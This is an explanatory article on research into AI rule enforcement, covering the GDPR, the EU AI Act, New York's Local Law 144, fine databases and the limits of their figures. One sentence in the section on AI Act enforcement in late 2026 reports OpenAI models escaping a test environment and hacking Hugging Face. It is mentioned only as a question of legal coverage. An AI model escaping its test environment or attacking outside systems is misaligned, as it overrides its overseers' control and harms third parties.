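# How researchers study the enforcement of AI rules

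## How AI rules are enforced and what gets recorded

Laws on artificial intelligence put duties on companies and public bodies. An employer may have to test a hiring tool for bias, a chatbot's maker may have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and some systems are banned from the market. Enforcers are public bodies, such as a national data protection authority or a city consumer agency, with the power to investigate breaches and act on them. Researchers study how enforcers use these powers and whether anyone behaves differently as a result.

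Most of what researchers know about the enforcement of AI rules comes from two laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to nearly every organisation that handles personal data, whether or not it uses AI. New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, has been in force since 2023. The EU AI Act, a much broader law written for AI, dates from 2024 and has hardly any enforcement record yet.

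### Law in books and law in action

In his 1910 article "Law in Books and Law in Action", the American legal scholar Roscoe Pound contrasted the rules printed in statutes and court reports with the rules that actually governed people's dealings with one another. Jurors quietly set aside laws they disliked, and police questioned suspects by methods the books forbade, so the books alone gave a false picture of American justice.

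The same gap shows up in data protection. Under the GDPR, organisations must explain in clear and plain language what they do with people's data. Shmuel Becher and Uri Benoliel studied 300 popular websites and found that almost 97% of the privacy policies scored below the recommended mark on a standard readability test. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites the result in a review of nearly three decades of research on EU data protection law. Readability scores are a crude measure, since they are based on the length of words and sentences, but that is unlikely to explain such a high figure.

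Pound's "action" covers more than punishment. Enforcers must first decide what the words of a rule mean. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, concluded that an AI model trained on personal data does not always count as anonymous. That opinion kept many trained models within reach of the GDPR without a case against any company. Enforcers also choose their targets, usually with too few staff. In interviews with the researcher Aaron Ceross, case officers at the UK's data protection authority said that tight resources shaped their priorities and inclined them towards cooperation over confrontation.

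Investigation and, very often, negotiation come next. For example, shortly before the AI Act's first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, wrote to ask them to look for banned practices among their AI systems, stop any they found and report back. None reported any, the supervisor told members of the European Parliament in a speech, *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* (Wiewiórowski, 2026). There may have been nothing to find, or the institutions may not have looked very hard. Either way, this was enforcement, and it produced no decision for researchers to count.

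Sanctions are the visible part of enforcement, but inaction is also a way of applying a rule. An authority that doesn't act on a complaint, or never inspects a whole industry, decides for the time being what the rule means in practice in that case or industry. Inaction leaves fewer records than any other way of applying a rule.

### From a breach to a published decision

Suppose a company ranks job applicants with software that breaks the rules. At this first stage, the company may be the only one that knows about the violation, or it may be unaware of it too.

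Somebody then has to notice the breach. A rejected applicant may complain, a journalist may write a story, or the enforcer may carry out its own inspection. Most applicants don't know that software ranked them, so many breaches go unnoticed and are never recorded.

If a complaint arrives, officials decide whether to open a case. Instead of opening one, they may reject the complaint as unfounded, pass it to another body, or call the company and get the problem fixed the same day. If they do open a case, they may drop it, settle it, issue a reprimand or an order, or impose a fine, and a court may later reduce the fine or cancel it.

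The last stage is publication. Some authorities publish full decisions, some black out the names, and some only put out press releases about big cases. Under the GDPR, each authority must report on its activities once a year but does not have to publish every decision.

Published decisions therefore include only the cases that made it through all of these stages. A country may have few published fines because its companies obey the law, its citizens seldom complain, or its authority rarely acts or rarely publishes its decisions. The number of fines per country does not show which of these explanations is right.

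### How the GDPR works

Every EU country has at least one independent data protection authority, and Germany has a national one and one for each federal state. Anyone who thinks an organisation has mishandled their data can complain to an authority for free. The authority must look into the complaint as far as is appropriate, and a complainant who hears nothing for three months can go to court.

Under the GDPR, authorities can fine an organisation, warn it that a plan is likely to break the law, reprimand it for a past breach, order it to change its practices or delete data, and restrict or ban its data processing. The maximum fine for the more serious breaches is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A ban can harm a company far more than a fine, so a study that counts only fines will miss some of the most severe interventions.

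Cross-border cases follow a procedure called the one-stop-shop. A company with establishments in the EU deals mainly with the "lead" authority, which is the one in the country of its main establishment. If a user in Vienna complains about a company based in Dublin, the Austrian authority receives the complaint and the Irish one leads the investigation. The Irish authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision. The final decision usually appears in the Irish record, even when the people affected live all over Europe.

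Companies without an EU establishment have no lead authority, so any national authority can act against them. Clearview AI, an American company with no EU establishment, built a facial recognition service from photographs scraped off the internet. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million, and the French and Greek authorities also ruled against it and ordered it to delete data, according to Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* (2026). If Clearview had had its European headquarters in Dublin, the same conduct might have produced a single case, recorded under Ireland. National totals therefore depend partly on whether and where companies are established in the EU.

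### AI under older law

The Clearview case did not depend on any law about AI, and for several years no European AI case did. Wiewiórowski reminded the Parliament that data protection authorities were already regulating AI before the AI Act was finished. The lawyer writing in Financier Worldwide goes further and calls the GDPR the EU's first effective enforcement framework for AI across all sectors. The lawyer is a partner in a firm that advises companies on such cases, and so has some reason to play up their importance, but the examples are solid. Spain's authority fined a financial institution €3 million in 2022 over commercial profiling. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company nearly €500,000 because its algorithms had turned down credit card applications with no human oversight and no adequate explanation.

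The best-known example involves Replika, a chatbot app made by the San Francisco company Luka that offers users a virtual companion. In February 2023, after press reports and tests of the app, the Italian authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. Its main concern was children, because Luka claimed to exclude minors but had no working age check. The authority later found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for using personal data and had not informed users properly. It fined the company €5 million in April 2025 and announced the fine in May.

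The case shows what outsiders see when every stage of enforcement works. Press reports and the authority's own tests brought the problem to light, and the authority issued a provisional order more than two years before the final outcome. A database of fines would record only one entry, dated 2025, and would omit the 2023 order, which affected the product immediately.

Data protection law applies to AI only where personal data is involved, so it is of little use when a factory robot's vision system fails. Enforcement was also uneven. Some authorities looked for AI cases while others mostly waited for complaints, and the Italian authority was among the most active. Cases like Luka's therefore reflect how active the Italian authority was as well as what the company did.

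### How the EU AI Act works

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices at the top level, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts CVs or scores people for credit, are the next level down and will carry the heaviest duties. Some other systems need only meet transparency rules. Separate provisions cover general-purpose AI models, the large models that chatbots and many other products run on.

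National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the EU AI Act's rules on AI systems. The role comes from product safety law, where such bodies check products like toys and machinery. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can monitor systems remotely, obtain documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties. Anyone may complain to them, and complaints feed into their surveillance work, but the Act does not give complainants the same right as the GDPR to take an authority that does not respond to court. Complaint figures under the two laws will therefore not be directly comparable.

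The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. From the start, it also had a role in cases where one company makes both the model and the system built on it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that amendments in July 2026 expanded the Office's role. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes exceptions that stay with national authorities. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has no part in enforcing the Act, which has no lead authority like the GDPR's.

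Penalties can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission itself can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

### Where AI Act enforcement stands in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the postponement to delays in both the technical standards and the national bodies that should have supervised compliance. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the revised schedule.

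| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models; deadline for states to name authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; start of enforcement for models, prohibitions, transparency and AI literacy |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; end of the transition period for labelling by older generative systems |
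| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

In early December 2026, all nine prohibitions apply, together with the transparency rules and the duties for general-purpose models. The literacy duty also applies, but companies now only have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, whereas the original text required them to ensure a sufficient level of it. The high-risk rules, which include the part of the Act closest to New York's hiring law, will not apply for another year.

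It is harder to establish who enforces the rules at national level. States had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. Euronews (2025) reported in September 2025 that seven of the 27 had a single point of contact, the body that speaks for a country's AI Act authorities, and that Ireland had designated some 15 authorities. A copy of the Commission's list from April 2026 shows eight states with a contact point: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, and also Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, whose decisions were still awaiting final adoption. The list gives no contact point for Germany, but by July the country's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, had a page about one, *Single Point of Contact*.

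Denmark shows how hard it is to count the countries that have appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act. In the summer of 2025, Cullen International, a regulatory research company, placed it among the few countries that had "designated or proposed" authorities for the AI Act and two other digital laws. A year later, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that the country had yet to appoint a national supervisor. These reports can both be true because Cullen's category combines proposals with designations. The documentary study *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) handles this better by tracking announced, proposed and designated authorities alongside draft and adopted national laws.

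The bodies on the Commission's list vary in type. Italy's contact point is its cybersecurity agency, Latvia's is a consumer protection body, Lithuania's is a communications regulator, and Spain has created an agency for AI. Enforcement of the GDPR, by contrast, went to authorities that mostly existed already and dealt with one subject, data protection.

So far, the public record at EU level consists of questions to companies. The Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September 2026, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), though this report comes from a small trade site and deserves some caution. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. As of early December 2026, no formal decision under the Act, such as a fine,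 an order or a finding of breach, appears to be public. National authorities may have undisclosed cases open.

Four months is a short time, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 people in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It is also not always clear what counts as a breach. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment that month and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, it was unclear whether the Act applied, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, takes that point from *New York Times* reporting, which also found that a lack of money and staff had held enforcement back.

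### How New York City's Local Law 144 works

Local Law 144 is small by comparison, and its simplicity has attracted researchers. It covers automated employment decision tools, which are software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates and substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

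For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the percentage of each sex and ethnic group that the tool selected, then divides it by the percentage for the most selected group. The result is the impact ratio. In an example in the rules reprinted with the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), the tool selected 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a very low one still complies once it has published the figure.

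The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023. It also wrote rules that narrowed the law's reach. Under these rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs that output more heavily than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. Employers judge for themselves whether their tool meets this definition. An employer who decides that it doesn't has nothing to publish, and the law does not require anyone to file an audit with the city. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or did not have to publish one, a situation researchers call null compliance.

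The penalties are modest. A first violation costs up to $500, later ones cost between $500 and $1,500, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days would owe at most $44,000 for the use itself, plus penalties for any failures to notify candidates.

Even a published audit may reveal little about the company that posts it. An employer can rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool if the employer contributes its own data or has never used the tool. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data. Auditors may also exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data from the ratios, as long as they justify the omission and report the group's numbers.

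### What researchers have studied so far

Researchers know the GDPR better than any other law, but even there they have mainly studied what is easy to study. Li and colleagues searched seven academic databases, plus Google Scholar as a check, for empirical work on EU data protection law published between 1995 and March 2022. The database searches returned 380 papers. At least two people screened each paper and voted on whether to keep it. The reviewers then sorted the papers they kept into studies of people's perceptions of the law, its intended effects, its wider impact on society and the economy, and the meaning of its vaguer concepts.

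Most of the data was either self-reported, from surveys and interviews in which people described their own knowledge or their own employer's compliance, or freely available on the web, such as privacy policies and cookie banners. Li and colleagues attribute this to convenience, and the pattern within their sample supports that explanation. More studies covered the right to see one's own data, which a researcher can test by sending a letter, than covered all the other individual rights combined. Several parts of the GDPR had not been studied at all.

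Studies of how people perceive and apply the law gave the least attention to the work of the authorities, and most of that attention went to fines. One team analysed 277 sanctions from two private databases and found that the most common ground was the lack of a legal basis. Another read 700 decisions and other documents from six authorities, but to build a method for assessing AI's impact on human rights rather than to study the authorities. Only one paper in the sample gathered data on the courts. The European Commission also drew on counts of the authorities' actions, along with a survey of public awareness, when it declared the GDPR an overall success after two years.

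Li and colleagues conclude that fines on large technology companies are a partial and easily misread measure of whether the GDPR works. In their view, the law operates mostly by making organisations build their own safeguards, so research should test whether those safeguards function. This is a fair point about effectiveness but a weaker reason to neglect enforcers, since a company's willingness to build safeguards presumably depends in part on whether it expects anyone to check. The review also covered only English-language, formally published work, a real limitation for a law that authorities apply in some two dozen languages, and it stops less than four years after the GDPR took effect, before most of the AI cases began.

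## Official statistics and databases of fines

The EU has no complete public record of its authorities' GDPR decisions, so researchers who want to count fines must first choose a list. The EDPB publishes yearly totals and a register of cross-border decisions. Most studies use collections of individual cases built by law firms, a campaign group and some academics. The collections' rules for including a case differ enough to change which country appears to fine the most.

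### Who keeps the lists

The nearest thing to an official count is a table in the EDPB's annual report, which gives the number and total value of the fines each country's authorities imposed. The report for 2025, *Clarity in action*, covers the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and the table's rows add up to 2,161 fines. The table has no case details, such as who was fined or why.

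The EDPB also keeps a register of final decisions under the one-stop-shop, the procedure for cross-border cases. The Spanish version, *Registro de las decisiones finales de la ventanilla única*, showed 1,612 entries in 2026, which users can filter by lead authority, topic and outcome. Recent entries include a Lithuanian dismissal of a case about the right to have data erased and a Swedish reprimand over access to data. The register therefore includes cases that ended without a fine, but it excludes purely national cases. It may also be incomplete. The EDPB counts 572 final one-stop-shop decisions in 2025 alone, so either the pace has risen steeply since 2018 or many decisions are missing from the register.

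Early researchers found no official collection of national decisions, so they used private ones. *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (2020), one of the first statistical studies of the subject, used an international law firm's online archive because each case came with labels and a link to the decision. This saved much work, but the study depended on the firm's choice of cases and labels.

The best-known collection is the *GDPR Enforcement Tracker*, a free website run by the law firm CMS. It lists only public fines that CMS has heard of, and CMS asks readers to send in any that are missing. The fines must also fall under the GDPR or its British counterpart. The Tracker excludes fines under competition law, telecoms law and older data protection law, but makes an exception for a limited number of "essential" fines under national e-privacy rules, which govern cookies and electronic marketing.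 It includes the €150 million fine that the French authority imposed on Infinite Styles Services, the company behind the online shop Shein, even though the case was largely about cookies. A small cookie fine would not count as essential, so the exception favours big cases.

The law firm DLA Piper publishes an annual survey that gives totals and commentary instead of a searchable list. The *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) covers the same 30 countries as the EDPB's table plus the United Kingdom, with help from local firms where needed, and relies on fines that authorities have publicly reported or disclosed. DLA Piper and the firm that runs the Tracker both advise companies on how to avoid fines, so they have good reason to record a penalty on a multinational quickly and much less reason to look for one of a few hundred euros, although the Tracker does hold many small Spanish fines.

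The campaign group noyb, which the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems founded to bring data protection complaints, runs GDPRhub, a public wiki where volunteers summarise decisions. The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA (2024), describes GDPRhub as a source of summaries of the most relevant decisions. This helps lawyers looking for an authority's reasoning, but such a selection cannot show how common any kind of decision is. The academic corpus GDPRxiv instead uses software to download documents from the authorities' own websites, so nobody has to judge which cases matter, but the corpus can include only what each website offers.

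### How many fines the Tracker holds

The EDPB's table can be used to estimate the Tracker's coverage rate, the share of all decisions that it contains. CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2026) reports 2,685 fines on 1 March 2026, 440 more than a year earlier. That increase is about 20% of the official figure of 2,161. For Spain, the country with the most entries, the Tracker gained 116 fines while the authority imposed 324, a rate of about 36%.

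| What is compared | CMS, added in the year to 1 March 2026 | EDPB, imposed in 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fines, complete entries only | 440 | 2,161 | 20% |
| Number of fines, all entries | 502 | 2,161 | 23% |
| Number of Spanish fines | 116 | 324 | 36% |
| Value as published | €487.6 million | €1,161.0 million | 42% |
| Value with the Amazon fine added back | €1,233.6 million | €1,161.0 million | 106% |

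These rates are rough, partly because the periods differ by two months. The Tracker also includes British fines, which the EDPB's table does not, and CMS's *Methodology & Contacts* (2026) explains that CMS assigns each fine to the year it was added to the database. Some of the 440 may therefore be older fines that CMS found late, so the true rate for fines imposed in 2025 is probably lower than 20%. However, CMS leaves fines with key details missing out of its main figures, and including them raises the rate to 23%. ISMS Forum's *Informe de Sanciones en RGPD*, a report from a Spanish information security association, counts 526 sanction decisions across Europe in 2025, which would be 24% of the official number.

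The late entries also make the Tracker a poor guide to trends. According to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2025), the previous year's growth was only 159 fines, so growth nearly tripled within a year. European authorities may not have become more active, since a change in how many fines they published, or in how quickly CMS found them, would produce the same jump.

A fine can be missing because the authority never published it or because the collector never entered it, and the Spanish figures help to separate the two. *More sanctions and higher fines* (2026), an article from the Spanish law firm ECIJA, counted 299 fines worth €40 million for 2025 from what the authority had published by late January. That is 92% of the number in the EDPB's table and about 88% of the value. If ECIJA and the EDPB counted the same kinds of fine, the Spanish authority publishes nearly all its fines,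 and the Tracker had included fewer than half of those available. Researchers can get most of the Spanish data from the authority's website.

The gap is wider still for Slovakia and Germany. CMS ranks Spain, Italy, Romania and Poland as the four countries with the most fines, and the lowest of the four has 106, so Slovakia and Germany can each have at most 106 complete entries for the whole period since 2018. In 2025 alone, the Slovak authority imposed 542 fines and the German authorities 499. Both totals exceed Spain's, so Spain ranks third in the official count for 2025, although it has led the Tracker's ranking for seven years running.

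### Where the money is

CMS's report and the EDPB's table nearly agree on the value of new fines after one correction. In 2021 Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million. A court annulled the fine on 12 March 2026, after the cut-off date for CMS's report, but CMS made a single exception and removed it from its figures. CMS's total still rose by €487.6 million, so new entries must have added about €1,234 million. The EDPB's table gives €1,161 million for 2025. The British fines, older cases and the extra two months can easily account for the 6% difference. DLA Piper's figure for the year to late January 2026 is also close, at about €1.2 billion.

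The Tracker thus contains nearly all the money from fines but misses most of the cases, because a handful of decisions produce almost the whole total. The following rows from the EDPB's table illustrate this. The averages and percentages are calculated from the table's figures.

| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total value | Average fine | Share of all fines | Share of all money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
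| Slovakia | 542 | €468,953 | €865 | 25% | 0.04% |
| Germany | 499 | €48,117,083 | €96,000 | 23% | 4% |
| Spain | 324 | €45,203,465 | €140,000 | 15% | 4% |
| Italy | 190 | €14,977,860 | €79,000 | 9% | 1% |
| France | 84 | €486,854,500 | €5.8 million | 4% | 42% |
| Ireland | 4 | €530,773,000 | €133 million | 0.2% | 46% |

Ireland and France together imposed 88 fines, worth about 88% of the European total. National averages are misleading because one or two large fines can make up most of a country's total. Ireland fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of data to China, while its other three fines total only €773,000. In Germany, the federal authority imposed two fines totalling €45 million on one telecommunications company. The remaining 497 German fines total about €3 million, or about €6,000 each.

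Those two German fines and the fines against TikTok and Shein were four of the year's 2,161 fines, but they made up about 62% of the money. Studies that measure enforcement in euros are therefore in effect studies of a few large companies and the authorities that supervise them. Almost no actual fine is close to the Tracker's overall average of €2.28 million. Researchers who want to know what happens to an ordinary clinic or shop need data on small fines, which are the ones most likely to be missing from the Tracker.

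### Problems in the official figures

The EDPB's table is a better benchmark than any private list, but it also has faults. The text above the table gives total fines for 2025 as €1,145,760,374, while the table's last line gives €1,160,958,216, which matches the sum of the rows. The difference, €15,197,842, is exactly how much the sum would fall if the Czech total, €141,000, were entered in Poland's row. An early draft probably contained that mistake, and the text kept the old sum after someone corrected the row. The error is only about 1.3%, but a study that quotes the text will report a different total from one that adds up the table.

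Authorities and lawyers also count differently. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg* (2026) reports seven corrective measures in 2025, six of them fines, whereas the EDPB's table lists seven fines for Luxembourg. The difference may come from counting a reprimand or an order as a fine. One case is a seventh of Luxembourg's total for the year, though it would hardly matter in Germany.

A Dutch case shows how hard it can be to assign a fine to a year. The Dutch authority fined the credit reference agency Experian in December 2023 without disclosing the amount. Experian objected, and in 2025 the authority announced a fine of €2.7 million. DLA Piper treats this as a 2025 fine. The EDPB's table cannot include it, because the Dutch total for 2025 is €1,205,000. Most likely, the authority attributes the fine to the year of its first decision. Both choices are defensible, but a researcher who combines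 the two sources could count the fine twice or miss it.

The sources also disagree on what counts as a GDPR fine. DLA Piper warns that it cannot separate French fines under the GDPR from those under e-privacy rules, so its French total of €1.1 billion since 2018 may be too high. The EDPB's French figure for 2025 probably has the same problem, since €486.9 million is hard to explain without e-privacy cases about cookies, such as Shein's. If so, a large part of the money in Europe's official GDPR statistics comes from fines under another law.

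### What authorities choose to publish

National publication rules explain part of the gap between imposed and recorded fines. CMS's *Executive Summary* (2026) notes that in some countries publishing a decision is a separate sanction, which the authority has to justify. Some authorities put even fines of a few hundred euros online, while others seem to publish only larger ones. CMS compared its entries with official statistics by random sampling and concluded that the real number of cases is probably much higher than the Tracker shows.

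Luxembourg is an extreme case because a secrecy rule in national law stops its authority from commenting on individual cases or publishing the details of a decision, as DLA Piper explains. For years, outsiders therefore could not get the decision behind Europe's second-largest GDPR fine, Amazon's, from the authority that issued it. They knew of the fine because Amazon had mentioned it in a financial filing. A smaller company with no duty to inform investors might have paid a fine in Luxembourg without it appearing in any database.

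Croatia tends to publish cases without names. The EDPB's selection of national cases includes two Croatian fines from late 2025, and neither entry names the company. One was €4.5 million on a telecoms company that gave a contractor in Serbia access to the data of nearly 850,000 customers without the required safeguards. The other was €1.5 million on a bank whose app copied the list of programs installed on its customers' phones. Together they make up 89% of the total value of fines Croatia imposed that year. CMS says it excludes fines on unknown companies from its statistics, although another page of the same report mentions only missing amounts and dates. If it does exclude them, its analysis would leave out most of the value of Croatia's fines that year.

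Such omissions distort comparisons between countries. CMS says that its data cannot explain Spain's long lead. It contrasts Spain with Sweden, whose authority prefers to advise and reprimand before fining. The official table supports that description, listing three Swedish fines in 2025 worth €23,350 in total. Sweden's short list in the Tracker therefore reflects few fines, but Slovakia's reflects missing entries, and readers cannot tell the difference from the Tracker alone.

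### Fines that courts cancel

A fine can also be annulled after it has been recorded. Companies often appeal against large fines, and the cases take years. Belgium's authority imposed four fines totalling €75,700 in 2025, including €40,000 on the data broker Infobel, which had appealed. The EDPB's table has no column for pending appeals or annulments.

Amazon's fine is the largest to have been overturned so far. The CNPD imposed it, and ordered Amazon to change its practices, after finding that the company's targeted advertising broke the GDPR. A first court upheld the decision in March 2025, but the higher Administrative Court annulled it a year later. The business magazine Paperjam reports two grounds. First, the CNPD had not carried out an analysis that the EU's Court of Justice has required before any GDPR fine since December 2023. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026),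 an article on the Cross-Border Data Forum's policy site, describes this as an analysis of the company's fault. Second, the CNPD had imposed the fine almost automatically after finding breaches, without considering whether another measure would be more suitable. The court sent the case back to the CNPD to carry out both assessments.

Although the case has disappeared from databases of fines, the judges largely upheld the findings of breaches, and Amazon had meanwhile changed its practices. In its statement on the judgment, the CNPD (2026) says that its main regulatory action, the order to comply, has worked. The CNPD has reason to stress this after losing the €746 million fine, but Paperjam also reports that Amazon now complies.

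In November 2024, the Italian authority decided to fine OpenAI €15 million, and it announced the fine that December. It had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and failed in its duties to inform users. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described it as the first generative AI fine under the GDPR. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025, and the authority later removed the decision from its website. On 18 March 2026, six days after the Amazon ruling, the court annulled the decision entirely.

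When the Court of Rome annulled the Italian data protection authority's order against OpenAI, people outside the case could not tell whether the judges had rejected the findings or only the size of the fine. The published reasoning showed that they had ruled on neither. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a commentary by the Italian law firm Advant Nctm, explains that the court decided the case on jurisdiction alone and never examined the alleged breaches. The marketing news site PPC Land likewise reports that the ruling rested almost entirely on one procedural point of EU data protection law. The ruling probably relates to the one-stop-shop rule. OpenAI had no EU establishment when Italy opened its investigation in March 2023, but it set up an Irish company in February 2024, before the Italian decision. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the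 EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce had noted that cases about continuing breaches should pass to the lead authority, which would then be Ireland's.

Researchers have to decide whether to count such fines. If they delete both, they treat Amazon, whose breaches the court largely confirmed, like OpenAI, whose conduct no court has judged. If they keep both, they overstate what authorities have achieved. DLA Piper's total of €7.1 billion since 2018, published two months before the ruling, includes the Amazon fine, while CMS's total of €6.11 billion does not. That fine accounts for about three quarters of the difference. Without it, Luxembourg, which DLA Piper places third in Europe, has imposed about €560,000 in nearly eight years. The OpenAI fine is presumably still in CMS's total, because the annulment came after 1 March and CMS made an exception only for Amazon.

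More corrections may follow, because Meta and TikTok were still challenging the binding decisions behind four of the ten largest fines at the end of 2025, according to the EDPB's list of court cases. Those fines total €2.34 billion, or 38% of the Tracker's total. A study of fine totals should therefore state when its author collected the data and how it treats fines under appeal.

### Lists of AI cases

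None of these databases was designed to find cases about AI. CMS sorts fines into nine types of violation, such as an insufficient legal basis or poor security, none of which concerns AI. The Italian fine on Luka, the maker of Replika, appears under media and telecoms. Researchers who want the AI cases in the Tracker have to search by company or read the summaries, and their results will depend on what they count as AI.

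That choice matters when there are so few cases. The subtitle of the Cross-Border Data Forum article lists one fine and "zero survivors", because the article counts only decisions about the period when ChatGPT was launched and its author knows of none apart from OpenAI's. This leaves out the Luka fine, even though DLA Piper describes Luka's Replika as a generative AI system and the Italian authority first acted against it in the same period. Including Luka gives two fines on generative AI companies and one annulment. Adding older uses of AI, such as facial recognition and automated credit decisions, would make the list much longer.

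Some newer databases follow cases instead of fines. *Enforcement initiative*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), covers action by both EU and national authorities and was last updated in mid-September 2026. Its dataset, *Enforcement Tracker*, is separate from the similarly named CMS database. It includes the AI Act, the GDPR and two EU laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. *Methodology and glossary*, the guide to the dataset, explains how CFG marks actions as closed and groups several actions under one case. An investigation, a fine and a court judgment can therefore appear as stages of a single dispute.

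CFG's main restriction is that it records only action against the biggest technology companies. This suits a project about the power of large platforms, but it would leave out most of the AI cases that authorities have brought so far, such as Hamburg's fine against a financial company that was not especially large over automated credit card refusals. Once national authorities begin to enforce the AI Act's rules on hiring or credit scoring, many of the companies involved will be employers and banks, which CFG will also leave out unless its rules change.

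The policy database Digital Policy Alert gives each case a timeline. Its entry *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* follows the OpenAI case from the opening of the investigation on 30 March 2023 to the annulment, and classifies it under AI development. This format is the most useful for the questions the OpenAI case raises, because it shows when each step happened and which steps were later overturned.

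*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, a database from the Irish research centre ADAPT, links each national authority to the articles of the Act that give it its powers, so users can distinguish a market surveillance authority from a ministry that only coordinates. It does not list cases, but this matters little for now because no formal decision under the Act appears to be public. Whoever starts the first list of cases will have to settle the questions that the GDPR databases settled haphazardly. Above all, the list will need to include orders, withdrawn products and cases closed without a sanction, because under product safety law these may well outnumber fines.

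### What the 1.3% figure measures

The most quoted criticism of GDPR enforcement is noyb's finding that, on average, 1.3% of cases ended in a fine. In *Data Protection Day* (2025), noyb used EDPB statistics for 2018 to 2023 and divided the number of fines by the number of cases, counting both complaints and investigations that authorities opened themselves. Slovakia had the highest rate at 6.84%, followed by Bulgaria at 4.19%. The Netherlands had the lowest at 0.03%, while France had 0.10% and Ireland 0.26%. noyb concludes that authorities have the powers they need but lack the will to use them.

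Official statistics are a sound choice, because a count from the Tracker would have missed most of the fines. The number of complaints is a poor denominator, however, because a complaint is an allegation, and some complaints are unfounded, concern matters outside the GDPR or repeat earlier reports. To illustrate how lax data protection is, noyb compares Spain's 378 fines from 15,128 complaints in 2022 with the 3.7 million speeding tickets issued in most of the country that year. But a speeding ticket follows a measurement of the breach by a camera or an officer. The comparable figure would be the share of proven GDPR breaches that led to a fine, which the complaint statistics do not contain.

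Timing and the one-stop-shop lower the ratio further. The Luka case, which began in 2023 and led to a fine only in 2025, would count towards noyb's denominator but not its numerator. Complaints that arrived in 2023 had hardly any time to produce a fine by the end of that year. One fine can also settle many complaints, and in a cross-border case these complaints count towards the totals of several countries, while the fine counts only towards the lead authority's total.

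The ratio also treats all fines alike. Slovakia, whose average fine in 2025 was €865, leads noyb's ranking, while Ireland, which imposed almost half of the total value of fines that year, is near the bottom. Noyb responds that Ireland acted against Meta only under pressure, and it attributes €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines up to 2023 to its own litigation. As a party to these disputes, noyb has an interest in this conclusion, but if the figure is right, a large share of Europe's enforcement depended on one organisation's willingness to sue.

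Authorities and their defenders reply that fines are only one of several measures under the GDPR. The Amazon judgment supports them, since the court faulted the CNPD for imposing a fine without considering the alternatives. In Luxembourg at least, an authority that fined every breach to improve its score on noyb's measure would lose in court.

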